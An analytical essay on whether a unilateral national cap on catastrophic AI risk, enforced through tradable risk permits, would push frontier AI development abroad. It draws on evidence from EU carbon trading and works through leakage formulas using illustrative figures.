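# Leakage of frontier AI development beyond a national cap on catastrophic risk

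## Background: risk permits, caps and leakage

Under a proposed national cap on catastrophic AI risk, a government would limit the total probability of catastrophe that the AI developers in its territory may create in a year, and would require each developer to hold permits for its share. The rules would apply to frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The design and its best-known difficulty both come from emissions trading. When one country charges for pollution and its neighbours do not, some of the polluting production can end up with the neighbours, which economists call leakage.

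A unilateral cap is one that a single country or group of countries adopts alone. "Home" is the jurisdiction with the cap, and "outside" is every jurisdiction without one. No government appears to have adopted a cap on AI risk, so most of the evidence on how such a cap would work comes from carbon markets.

### How cap-and-trade works

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) began in 2005 and covers power stations, heavy industry and, more recently, aviation and shipping. According to the European Commission, the EU caps the total greenhouse gas that covered operators may emit and issues allowances up to that cap. Each allowance is a right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The EU auctions most allowances and gives the rest away, and firms may trade them or keep them for later years. Each year every operator reports its emissions and surrenders one allowance per tonne.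 Operators that fall short pay a fine, which rose from €40 to €100 per tonne in 2008. The cap shrinks every year, and the current rules aim to bring emissions 62% below the 2005 level by 2030.

Trading determines which plants cut their emissions. If an allowance costs €70, a plant that can avoid a tonne of emissions for €30 will do so and sell the spare allowance, while a plant that would have to spend €150 will buy one. Total emissions stay at the cap whichever plants make the cuts, and the allowance price settles near the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to meet the cap.

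Setting the cap at the right level took the EU several years. Regulators had no reliable emissions data for the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, so they worked from estimates and issued more allowances than firms needed. The price of an allowance fell to zero in 2007. By 2023, emissions from European power and industry plants were about 47% below 2005 levels, a fall that the Commission credits partly to the system. A regulator of AI risk would start with far worse data than the EU had in 2005.

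### Free allocation

The EU has given industry most of its allowances free because of leakage. A steelmaker that must buy an allowance for every tonne it emits may lose sales to a foreign rival that buys none. *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, describes the method. The Commission lists sectors at high risk of leakage, based on how much they emit and how much they trade. For each product it calculates a benchmark, the average emissions per unit of output at the cleanest 10% of installations. A plant in a listed sector receives free allowances equal to its output multiplied by the benchmark. If the benchmark is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes and emits 2,000 gets 1,500 allowances free and buys 500.

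A plant that receives free allowances still has a reason to cut emissions, because each tonne it avoids leaves it with one more allowance to sell or one fewer to buy at the market price. But free allocation lowers the plant's total bill, which is what a firm considers when it decides whether to stay.

The EU gave away almost all allowances in the first phase of its Emissions Trading System and around 90% in the second. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that until 2012 both power companies and carbon-intensive industries received more free allowances than they emitted. A study that finds no industry leaving the EU in that period is therefore looking at firms that, on balance, gained from the system. Auctioning became the normal method in 2013, but mainly for electricity. Even under the benchmarks for 2026 to 2030, industry would get free allowances for about 75% of its emissions on average,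 according to *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks for consultation*, a Commission announcement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles.

The EU is replacing free allowances in a few sectors, including steel and cement, with a charge on imports called the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). Under current law, free allocation in those sectors ends in 2034. In July 2026 the Commission proposed giving companies free allowances for longer if they commit to climate investments (Dwyer, 2026).

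### Catastrophe probability as the unit

An AI model can create risk during both training and deployment. Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Deployment is the use of a trained model, whether inside the company that built it or by customers. With hosted access, customers send requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's machines and never receive the weights. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model.

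The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two sources of danger that roughly match this division. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties. It depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up month by month. Carbon permits need no such distinction, because each tonne counts the same wherever in the process it arises.

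A risk permit is a tradable right to add a stated amount to the probability of catastrophe in a stated period. The natural unit is one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) per year. Nobody has written rules for such permits, but the EU design carries over fairly directly. The government decides how many basis points to issue for the year and auctions them or gives them out. An assessor estimates how much probability each developer's training runs and deployed models add. The developer then surrenders one permit per basis point. If it is short, it must buy more permits or reduce its risk, for example by postponing a run, doing more safety work before release, or limiting who may use a model.

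The assessor is the weak point of a permit system. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes an "ecosystem" of third-party risk assessors, but concedes that this would need more preparation than its other options and might be hard to run competently. A bill that the developer Anthropic drafted for Congress in 2026 would use independent evaluators under the Commerce Department. Truthout, in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, points out that the laboratories themselves might pay them. Those evaluators would judge only whether a model crosses a danger line, while a permit system needs a numerical estimate of risk.

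The risk estimates used to set a developer's permit obligations would probably be rough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome over 2025 to 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk under business as usual. Their collective judgments agreed with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is close enough for a broad warning, but a tenfold difference could mean that a developer has to surrender 100 permits instead of 10. The survey also counted any event with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, whereas Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so a law would have to choose a definition before risk could be measured in basis points. Nor could a regulator check the estimates afterwards, as it can measure emissions from a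 smokestack, because a year without a catastrophe would be likely whether the true risk was 10 basis points or 100.

A developer that has released its model's weights publicly cannot stop the monthly risk by withdrawing the model, as it could if it only hosted the model. The law would have to specify whether the developer owes permits every year after release or a lump sum at release.

Small independent risks very nearly add up. Risks of 50 and 30 basis points combine to 79.85, so a regulator can treat permits as a simple sum. Larger risks need a conversion, which Gan provides. The hazard in each period is the chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If the hazards sum to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year sums to 0.12 and gives a probability of about 11%.

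### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, developer A creates 60 basis points of risk a year without a cap, and developer B creates 40. The government caps the total at 60 and gives out permits in proportion to each developer's uncapped risk, 36 to A and 24 to B. Cutting x basis points costs x² million dollars for A and 3x² million dollars for B, so each further cut costs more than the last, and B pays more than A for a cut of the same size.

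Without trading, A would cut 24 and B would cut 16. But B's sixteenth cut costs nearly $100 million and A's twenty-fifth costs about half that, so both gain if A cuts more and sells B the permits it frees. They stop trading when the next cut would cost both the same. At that point A has cut 30, B has cut 10 and a permit trades at $60 million.

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before the cap (basis points) | 60 | 40 | 100 |
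| Free permits | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Risk after trading (basis points) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Cost of the cuts | $900m | $300m | $1,200m |
| Permits sold (−) or bought (+) | −$360m | +$360m | 0 |
| Net cost with free permits | $540m | $660m | $1,200m |
| Net cost with free permits but no trading | $576m | $768m | $1,344m |
| Net cost if the government auctions every permit | $2,700m | $2,100m | $4,800m |

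The price of $60 million per basis point is the cost of the last cut in risk that the cap forced, and doesn't measure how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who valued the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion would put the expected harm from one basis point of risk at $10 billion, and would conclude that a cap with a $60 million price was much too loose.

The last row matters for leakage because auctioning leads to exactly the same cuts as free allocation but makes A's bill and its motive to leave five times larger.

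### The nearest published proposals

The closest published scheme to this one is Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which appeared on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026 as his own view. It would cap the total computing power, or compute, available for high-stakes training runs and let developers trade permits for it. Independent evaluators would assign each developer a risk multiplier. A developer with strong safeguards might need half a permit per unit of compute, while a careless one might need two. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

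The cap therefore applies to risk-weighted compute, which Christoph prefers because providers already meter and bill compute. The cap would limit the probability of catastrophe only as far as the multipliers tracked risk intensity, which is the probability of catastrophe created by each unit of AI activity. He grants that "compute is not harm", and he expects some developers to split their runs to stay below the threshold. He does not discuss developers who leave the jurisdiction.

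In *AI Cap-and-Trade* (January 2026, revised May 2026), Bornstein and Bedi propose capping the power that companies use to run models for customers, but not the power used for training. Their aim is to cut AI's energy use and help smaller companies and academics compete, rather than to limit catastrophic risk. They surmise that companies would relocate if they had to buy allowances. They call this "AI leakage" and would give the allowances away to prevent it.

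Their remedy has a drawback that their proof leaves out. They show that a company will perform fewer computations if it pays an allowance price on top of its running costs, but the proof holds the company's allocation fixed. Their allocation formula instead multiplies an efficiency benchmark by the number of computations the company performs. A company at the benchmark would therefore earn enough allowances to cover each extra computation, and would have no reason to perform fewer. The scheme would still reward efficiency but would no longer cap the total. The EU also ties free allowances to output, but it scales down everyone's free allocation when claims exceed the amount available. López Hernández reports that this cut industry's free allowances by close to 14% between 2013 and 2020. A probability cap with free permits would need a similar rule.

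Other writers would cap compute without the risk weights. Miotti's *Taking control* (2023) recommends a global limit on the compute that goes into any one system. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario presented as a recommendation, a coalition of countries limits the production of computing hardware and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the passage of *AI 2040* in which governments auction permits and the holders trade them freely.

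*How to pace the US frontier* gives an example of a rule that limits probability itself, under which each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. The rule caps each company's risk but not the total, and it doesn't allow trading. By Gan's formula, five companies that each stayed at the ceiling for a year would together create about a 45% probability of catastrophe, and a sixth company would raise it further. Gan observes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total probability directly. A fixed stock of risk permits would do the same.

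Governments have not come close to adopting risk permits or a cap on risk. *LLM Harms* (2025) described cap-and-trade for computation as a proposal that still needed pilots. The EU AI Act, as Bornstein and Bedi note, uses computation counts to decide which models need closer oversight, but it does not limit total computation. The United States came closest to controlling releases in mid-2026. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter piece by a former White House staffer, describes a de facto licensing regime in which officials withdrew public access to one Anthropic model and restricted an OpenAI model to a few companies, with no published standard for approval. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that in July the administration was weighing an independent body to vet models. Neither the licensing regime nor the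 proposed body involves a cap or risk permits. By December, after the congressional elections, 80,000 Hours still expected a strong standalone AI law to be hard to pass over the president's veto, according to its article *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

### What leakage means for AI

Leakage is the increase in risk abroad that a national risk cap causes. Suppose A and B cut their combined risk by 40 basis points, and a developer abroad wins some of their customers, expands, and adds 10 basis points of risk as a result. World risk falls by 30 basis points, and leakage is 10, or a quarter of the reduction at home. Increases in risk abroad that would have happened without the cap do not count as leakage.

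The definition covers two routes. In relocation, a home developer moves its company, staff or training runs outside the cap. In displacement, developers outside the cap grow because home developers face limits, without anyone moving. Bornstein and Bedi use "AI leakage" only for relocation, and López Hernández likewise describes carbon leakage as businesses transferring their activities abroad.

A home government cannot ignore either route, because its residents also bear risk created abroad. Carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, and a loss of control over AI would likewise reach people far from the data centre where it began.

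Concern about leakage is as old as the detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues considered safety standards and perhaps licences rather than a cap, but they still listed "regulatory flight" among their open questions, because rules that drove companies to laxer jurisdictions could prove counterproductive. They thought it promising to regulate the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer is based. They reasoned that people seldom emigrate to get a different model and that companies want to serve them where they are.

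## When a national cap would only move the risk

In the extreme case of regulatory flight, a national cap would achieve nothing because all the risk it removed at home would reappear abroad. American politicians and companies already use a version of this argument against slowing AI down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), US laboratories and policymakers fear that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

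Both statements concern which country leads, but a country could lose its lead while the world became safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, addresses global safety. It warns that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

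Applied to a national cap, the argument has four premises:

1. The cap reduces AI activity at home, such as training runs and deployments.
2. The lost activity reappears outside.
3. Each unit of that activity carries at least as much risk outside as it did at home.
4. A catastrophe harms everyone, wherever it starts.

If all four conditions hold in full, the cap leaves home residents facing as much risk as before. Each probably holds only in part, so the cap's benefit to them depends on how much of the reduction in risk from domestic development is offset by added risk from development abroad.

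### Where the argument is weak

A developer can meet a cap on the probability of catastrophe through safety work as well as by cancelling training runs. The safety work listed in Anthropic's policy includes filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, monitoring of how staff and AI systems use models inside the company, and protection of the weights against theft. If such work lowers the assessed risk far enough, the developer doesn't need to move any activity abroad. This is the main advantage of capping risk rather than computing power, since a developer can meet a fixed limit on compute only by using less of it.

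How far safety work can go depends on how tight the cap is. Williams and Freund describe one limit in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI. Anthropic used to plan for a security standard that would protect model weights against theft by hostile states. It now lists that standard only among its recommendations for the whole industry, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, claims that still higher standards are not currently possible. If developers could meet a cap only with protection of that kind, their only option would be to do less development.

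The law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that safety rules slow developers much. He writes that companies report smoother development under well-designed rules and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He is discussing procedures such as licensing, disclosure and compulsory testing, and he notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. His evidence therefore gives some reason to expect that a loose cap would be cheap to meet, but it has little bearing on a cap tight enough to push the permit price to $60 million.

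Work that home developers give up can move elsewhere only if developers there have the chips, staff and customers for it. Computing power is the clearest constraint if the capped country is the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 times. At either ratio, if a cap greatly reduced American training, Chinese developers could make up only a small part of the reduction.

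That constraint might loosen over time. The UN climate panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC, 2007) describes how one country's climate policy can raise emissions elsewhere even if no factory moves. The policy lowers world demand for fossil fuels, so the price drops and other countries burn more. Similarly, if capped developers ordered fewer chips, developers outside the cap might get them sooner or more cheaply, unless export controls prevented it.

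Abiri's evidence on how quickly AI capabilities spread can support arguments for or against a national cap. On a popular public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He infers that deregulation cannot secure a lasting lead, so a country gives up little by regulating. But foreign developers who can catch up that fast can also serve the customers that domestic developers turn away because of the cap.

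Forecasts that a cap will drive AI development abroad often come from the companies that would have to buy the permits. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that as governments compete over AI rules, companies behave strategically and sometimes try to capture the rules. A developer's warning that activity will leave is therefore partly a bargaining position, and evidence on whether firms actually move should count for more.

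Anthropic's warning also concerns a single company, and the sceptic's case is easier to make for a company than for a country. When one company pauses, its rivals in the same city can hire its staff and win its customers within weeks. A national cap constrains those rivals too, so only foreign developers can fill the gap. Anthropic makes an exception even for itself. It promises to delay as needed if it is about to have a model that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. A country with a secure lead over all others would be in a similar position.

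A training run does not obviously become more dangerous when it takes place abroad. A foreign developer some months behind the frontier is repeating an advance that others have already made and studied, so what Gan calls step hazard may be smaller. China also has its own controls. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) reports that Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release.

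Other facts suggest higher risk abroad. The Chinese reviews do not cover changes developers make after release, according to Euronews. Because the reviews are partly concerned with political content, they may also reveal little about catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese AI companies publish the weights of their best models, which nobody can then withdraw.

A home developer that relocates would probably also become more dangerous. Outside the cap, it would pay no permit price, so precautions it took only to save permits would now only cost it money. The permit bill is also proportional to risk, so the developers that create the most risk per dollar earned have the most to gain by leaving.

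The claim that a catastrophe harms everyone wherever it starts is the hardest to dispute, at least for a loss of control over AI or an engineered pandemic. It is weaker for smaller disasters, since an attack on one country's power grid could be severe enough to count as a catastrophe and still leave most other countries unharmed. If models developed in the capped country mainly endangered its own residents, moving some of the development abroad would still protect them. But people anywhere can use a hosted model, and a government can shut down a data centre only on its own territory, so the risk to those residents could be harder to manage once it has moved.

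### Measuring how much leaks

The leakage rate, written L, is leakage divided by the reduction in home risk. The IPCC defines the rate for carbon the same way. At 0% the world gets the whole benefit of the home reduction, and at 100% it gets none.

*Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) describes a case of complete leakage inside the EU's carbon market. A Dutch policy cuts emissions from Dutch electricity production by one tonne, but the Netherlands then imports more electricity and power stations in neighbouring countries emit one tonne more, so total emissions do not change.

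For AI, suppose that home developers create a 1.0% probability of catastrophe a year and outside developers create 0.5%. The government caps home risk at 0.4%. Some activity shifts, and outside risk rises to 0.65%. Home risk has fallen by 0.6 percentage points and outside risk has risen by 0.15, so

L = 0.15 / 0.6 = 25%.

If the home and outside risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is one minus the probability that neither occurs. This is 1 − (0.99 × 0.995), or about 1.50%, before the cap and 1 − (0.996 × 0.9935), or about 1.05%, after it. The cap therefore reduces total risk by about 30% despite the leakage.

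The risks at home and abroad might not be independent. Developers in different countries could all rely on training methods that share an undetected flaw, so catastrophes at home and abroad would tend to occur in the same circumstances. If the two risks overlapped completely, the total would equal the larger of them, and the cap would reduce it from 1.0% to 0.65%, a drop of 0.35 percentage points instead of 0.45.

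### Risk that the cap never covered

Without leakage, total risk would fall to about 0.90%, and even a complete ban on frontier AI at home would leave the outside 0.5%. That 0.5% reflects incomplete coverage, while leakage is only the extra 0.15 points that the cap causes. Stopping leakage would therefore only bring outside risk back to 0.5%. Outside risk would fall further only if outside developers removed risk that they would have created anyway, whether because their own governments cap them or because they want to keep selling to home customers.

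Critics of unilateral action often confuse leakage with incomplete coverage. The objection that China would still build dangerous models after an American cap is about coverage, unless the cap makes China build more of them or build them less safely. 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and infers that whatever worries people about American AI today will come from China about half a year later. A cap on American developers alone would leave that later danger in place without having caused it.

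Incomplete coverage matters more if outside risk is closer to home risk than the example assumes. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post by a researcher who has studied Chinese AI regulation, treats catastrophe from Chinese AI as nearly as worrying as catastrophe from American AI, because it puts the American lead at a year at most. If outside risk in the example were also 1.0%, the same cap without leakage would cut the total by 30% instead of 40%.

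For a country with little frontier development of its own, the main problem is how little a national cap would cover. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that strict and broad rules in the UK alone might deny citizens the benefits of AI without significantly reducing global risks, but that doing nothing would leave the UK with few tools to protect them. Suppose a small country accounts for 0.05 percentage points of a worldwide risk of 1.5% and cuts its share by 0.03 points with no leakage. The worldwide risk would fall by a tenth as much as it would if the larger country in the example adopted a cap with a leakage rate of 50%. The leakage rate alone therefore cannot show whether a cap is worthwhile, because the benefit also depends on the size of the domestic reduction.

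### A formula for the leakage rate

The objections to the argument correspond to three quantities. Let s be the share of the home reduction that developers achieve through safety work. Let d be the share of displaced activity that reappears outside. Let r be the risk intensity of that activity outside, divided by what it would have been at home. Then

L = (1 − s) × d × r.

Suppose the cap requires home developers to cut risk by C basis points. They achieve s × C of the cut through safety work and the remaining (1 − s) × C by cancelling training runs. If each cancelled run would have carried i basis points of risk, they cancel (1 − s) × C / i runs. Outside developers carry out a share d of these, and each one adds r × i basis points, so outside risk rises by (1 − s) × d × r × C. Dividing by C gives the leakage rate, (1 − s) × d × r.

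The formula is an illustration, not an established result. Nobody has measured s, d or r for AI, and the values are invented to show how the three interact.

Suppose the home developers in the worked example had planned ten training runs with 10 basis points of risk each. The cap requires them to remove 60 basis points. They remove 30 by making seven of the runs safer and 30 by cancelling the other three, so s is 0.5. If d is 0.4, outside developers add the equivalent of 1.2 runs. If r is 1.5, each of those carries 15 basis points, so outside risk rises by 18 basis points. The leakage rate is 18/60, or 30%.

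Now suppose 60% of the displaced activity reappears outside the cap and is four times as dangerous there. Outside developers add the equivalent of 1.8 runs at 40 basis points each, or 72 basis points in total. The leakage rate is 120%, so the cap has increased total risk.

| Case | s | d | r | Leakage rate | Home + outside risk after the cap (150 basis points before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything moves, at equal risk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 150 |
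| Moderate displacement | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 30% | 108 |
| Displacement to careless developers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 120% | 162 |
| Careless developers, but mostly safety work at home | 0.9 | 0.6 | 4 | 24% | 104 |

The last two rows differ only in how home developers meet the cap. When safety work provides 90% of the reduction, developers displace so little activity that even very careless rivals add little risk. A higher s also means rivals can be more dangerous before the cap backfires. With d at 0.6, leakage reaches 100% at an r of about 3.3 when s is 0.5, and at about 17 when s is 0.9.

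The leakage rate r depends on how risky the cancelled runs were. In the example, developers cancelled three runs that had received no extra safety work. Suppose they had first made all ten runs safer, at 7 basis points each, and then cancelled enough of them to reach the cap. They would have had to cancel about 4.3 runs instead of 3. The same outside run at 15 basis points would be more than twice as risky as the run it replaced, and the leakage rate would be 43% instead of 30%. Safety work reduces leakage when it lets developers avoid cancelling runs, but if they cancel the safer runs anyway, they give up more activity for each basis point they remove.

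### Leakage above 100%

A developer may sincerely believe that its own restraint would increase total risk, and Anthropic's procedures allow for this. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. If it relies partly on such an argument to proceed while industry-wide risk is high, its policy requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. When the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

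Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they also describe how such reasoning can go wrong. Anthropic's earlier policy included a pledge to pause and an exception if competitors failed to take similar precautions. Williams and Freund argue that keeping both would have given the company a reason to claim its marginal contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. Developers under a national cap would have the same incentive to exaggerate d and r, and a regulator that could measure neither would struggle to prove them wrong.

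Economic theory supports the idea that a partial rule can make things worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and the specialist firms that adapt it. When the regulator imposes a weak safety requirement on the specialists alone, the final products can become less safe than with no rule, because the requirement lets the general-purpose developer cut its own costs. Regulating the general-purpose developer alone improves safety slightly in the paper's worked example. The model covers firms along a supply chain, not countries, so it does not estimate leakage from a national cap. But it gives a reason to consider how actors outside a rule will respond before assuming that some regulation is better than none.

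Leakage from a national cap exceeds 100% only if developers meet much of the cap by cutting activity, a large share of that activity reappears abroad, and it is several times more dangerous there. This is most plausible when a small country with capable developers sets a very tight cap and a careless rival nearby has spare chips and wants the developers' staff. It is less plausible for the United States while it has most of the world's computing power.

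### Why a tonne is easier to track than a training run

*Carbon leakage and international climate change law* notes that a tonne of carbon does the same damage everywhere. A regulator therefore only has to count tonnes. A foreign steel plant may emit more per tonne of steel than the plant it replaces, but an inspector can measure the difference. In the formula, r for steel is a ratio between two measurable numbers.

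For AI, r is a ratio of two rough risk estimates. A tenfold error in r would be unsurprising, and it would turn a leakage rate of 30% into 300% or 3%. A regulator might therefore know exactly which training run had moved and to which country, and still not know whether total risk had gone up.

Risk may also be far more concentrated than emissions. Suppose ten projects outside the cap create 50 basis points of risk, but one reckless project creates 45 of them. Average risk per project is 5 basis points, half that of a domestic run before the cap. With s at 0.5 and d at 0.4, as in the moderate displacement case, using this average gives a leakage rate of 10%. If the displaced work goes to the nine careful projects, the true rate is about 1%. If it all goes to the reckless project at the same risk per run, the rate is 90%.

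A government worried about leakage would learn more from identifying the most dangerous outside projects, and asking whether they would gain staff, chips or customers from the cap, than from estimating average leakage. One such project could also create more risk than the cap removes. If it created a 5% risk by itself, cutting home risk from 1.0% to 0.4% would lower the total by only about a tenth, even without leakage.

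### When risk falls outside as well

Leakage can also be negative, meaning that the home cap reduces risk elsewhere. *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) shows how this might happen with carbon, using a model of a carbon tax on one of two goods. Consumers switch to the untaxed good, which raises emissions there. But producers of the taxed good also replace carbon with other inputs, such as capital. That draws capital away from the untaxed producers, who then make less and emit less.

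Elliott and Fullerton tested the idea in a larger model with many countries and goods. Earlier models of that kind had suggested that leakage might offset 15% to 25% of emission cuts. Elliott and Fullerton found that whether the negative effect outweighs the positive ones depends on how easily producers and consumers can switch between alternatives. The AI equivalent would be a cap that leads home developers to hire more safety researchers and use more compute for testing, leaving less of both for outside developers. The size of that effect is unknown, but it would be weak in countries that share few researchers or chip suppliers with the home country.

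Safety methods that spread abroad could matter more. A permit price gives home developers a reason to find cheaper ways of reducing risk, and if they publish the results, outside developers can adopt them at little cost. Abiri describes how knowledge of AI spreads through open publication, leaks and researchers who change employers. He uses this to show that a national lead does not last, but safety methods could spread in the same ways. Methods that also make a product more reliable would spread best, because developers outside the cap have no permits to save and would have little reason to adopt a method that only adds time and expense.

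Rules can spread too. Anderljung and colleagues mention the "California Effect" and the "Brussels Effect", in which companies voluntarily follow Californian or EU rules elsewhere. A developer that sells everywhere may find it simpler to build every model to the strictest standard. A risk cap would spread less easily than a product standard, because no company would volunteer to buy permits for activity the cap does not cover. But the testing and safeguards that companies adopted so that they needed fewer permits could become their normal practice elsewhere.

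The closest AI example is Anthropic's policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023, and they say such frameworks helped shape California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This shows that written commitments spread, but a fall in risk would be stronger evidence. Weaker commitments may spread too. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will treat Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

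Finally, outside developers' progress may depend on home developers. The AI Futures Project expects slower development in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion for some kinds of slowdown. If they are right, the effect on the number of foreign training runs could be negative, and so could d. *America First*, a newsletter article, points out that some people who fear China would overtake a slower United States also argue that Chinese progress depends on American models.

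The formula needs an extra term to include safety methods and rules that spread, since they reduce risk that already existed outside. Let O be outside risk before the cap, and g the fraction of it that the spread of methods or rules removes. Then

L = (1 − s) × d × r − (g × O) / C.

In the moderate-displacement case, outside risk rose by 18 basis points, and existing outside risk, O, was 50. If outside developers also adopted methods that halved their existing risk, it would fall by 25 basis points. Outside risk would then fall by 7 basis points on net, for a leakage rate of about −12%, and a cap that removed 60 basis points at home would remove 67 worldwide. The methods would have to remove 36% of existing outside risk to cancel the displacement.

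## What carbon markets show about leakage

Economists have looked for leakage from carbon markets for about two decades. Their results give a rough idea of how much activity a unilateral cap relocates and a better idea of which activities move most easily.

### The channels of leakage

Economists sort leakage by its cause. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews research on carbon markets around the world and distinguishes five channels through which it occurs.

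Companies usually warn about the competitiveness channel, in which foreign mills win sales from steelmakers that pay for carbon. Over a longer period, steelmakers may also build their next mill abroad, which economists call investment leakage. For AI, the lost sales correspond to displacement, and the mill abroad corresponds to relocation.

In the energy channel, fuel prices fall and countries without a carbon price burn more fuel. A fall in chip prices would be the AI counterpart. The technology channel usually lowers emissions in those countries, because cleaner methods that firms develop under a carbon price spread to them.

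The income channel is harder to predict. A carbon price changes what people earn and buy, which changes how much other countries produce. Modellers disagree about whether this raises or lowers emissions abroad.

Internal leakage happens inside the regulating country. Carbon markets often exempt small emitters, and in some models production shifts to exempt firms that pollute more. A risk cap that covered only the largest developers could cause the same problem.

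### What economic models predict

Chen and colleagues searched two databases of academic papers in May 2024 and kept 79 relevant studies. Of these, 41 used models to predict leakage and 38 looked at what happened after a carbon market began. The reviewers then dropped 15 of the 38 because of weaknesses such as a poor comparison group, which left 64 studies. They didn't screen the modelling studies because they had no standard test of quality for them. They analysed the predictions and the observed outcomes separately.

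Comparable leakage rates from 25 of the modelling studies ranged from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27.27%. Chen and colleagues call the mean illustrative and warn against applying it to any particular market.

An earlier review, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014), found about half as much leakage. It covered 25 studies and reported a mean of 14% without border charges. The reviews probably differ partly because they cover different kinds of model. General equilibrium models simulate a whole economy, in which prices adjust until supply matches demand everywhere. Chen and colleagues found that these models predict leakage about 17 percentage points lower than other models, many of which cover only energy or a single polluting industry. Branger and Quirion found the opposite, that general equilibrium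 models predict more leakage.

The two reviews agree more closely about border adjustments, which charge importers what domestic producers pay for carbon. Chen and colleagues estimate that an adjustment lowers the leakage rate by about 8 points, which would reduce the mean rate from 27% to about 19%. Branger and Quirion put the reduction at 6 points. Some leakage would remain partly because border charges affect only the competitiveness channel, not leakage through cheaper fuel. In the newer review, subsidies tied to output, which resemble the EU's free allowances, lowered leakage by about 6.5 points, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Leakage rates were also lower when a scheme covered more of the world's emissions.

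In the models, a higher carbon price was not associated with a higher leakage rate. The rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home, so it can stay the same when a higher price raises both, even though more tonnes leak. Firms may also respond to a high price by replacing their equipment instead of reducing production. For AI, this suggests that the tightness of a cap alone would not determine the leakage rate.

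### What happened in practice

The observational studies compare regulated firms or places with similar unregulated ones, or track them before and after a scheme began. Chen and colleagues pooled their results in four groups:

| What researchers measured | Evidence | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 13 estimates, 3 studies | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
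| Transfer of emissions within a firm | 4 studies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Power generation outside the regulated area | 60 estimates, 4 studies | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| — coal plants only | part of the 60 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| — other plants only | part of the 60 | 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.83 |
| Investment | 25 estimates, 4 studies | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The confidence interval is the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. When it includes zero, the researchers cannot rule out that the scheme had no effect. Of the four main groups, only investment has an interval that excludes zero.

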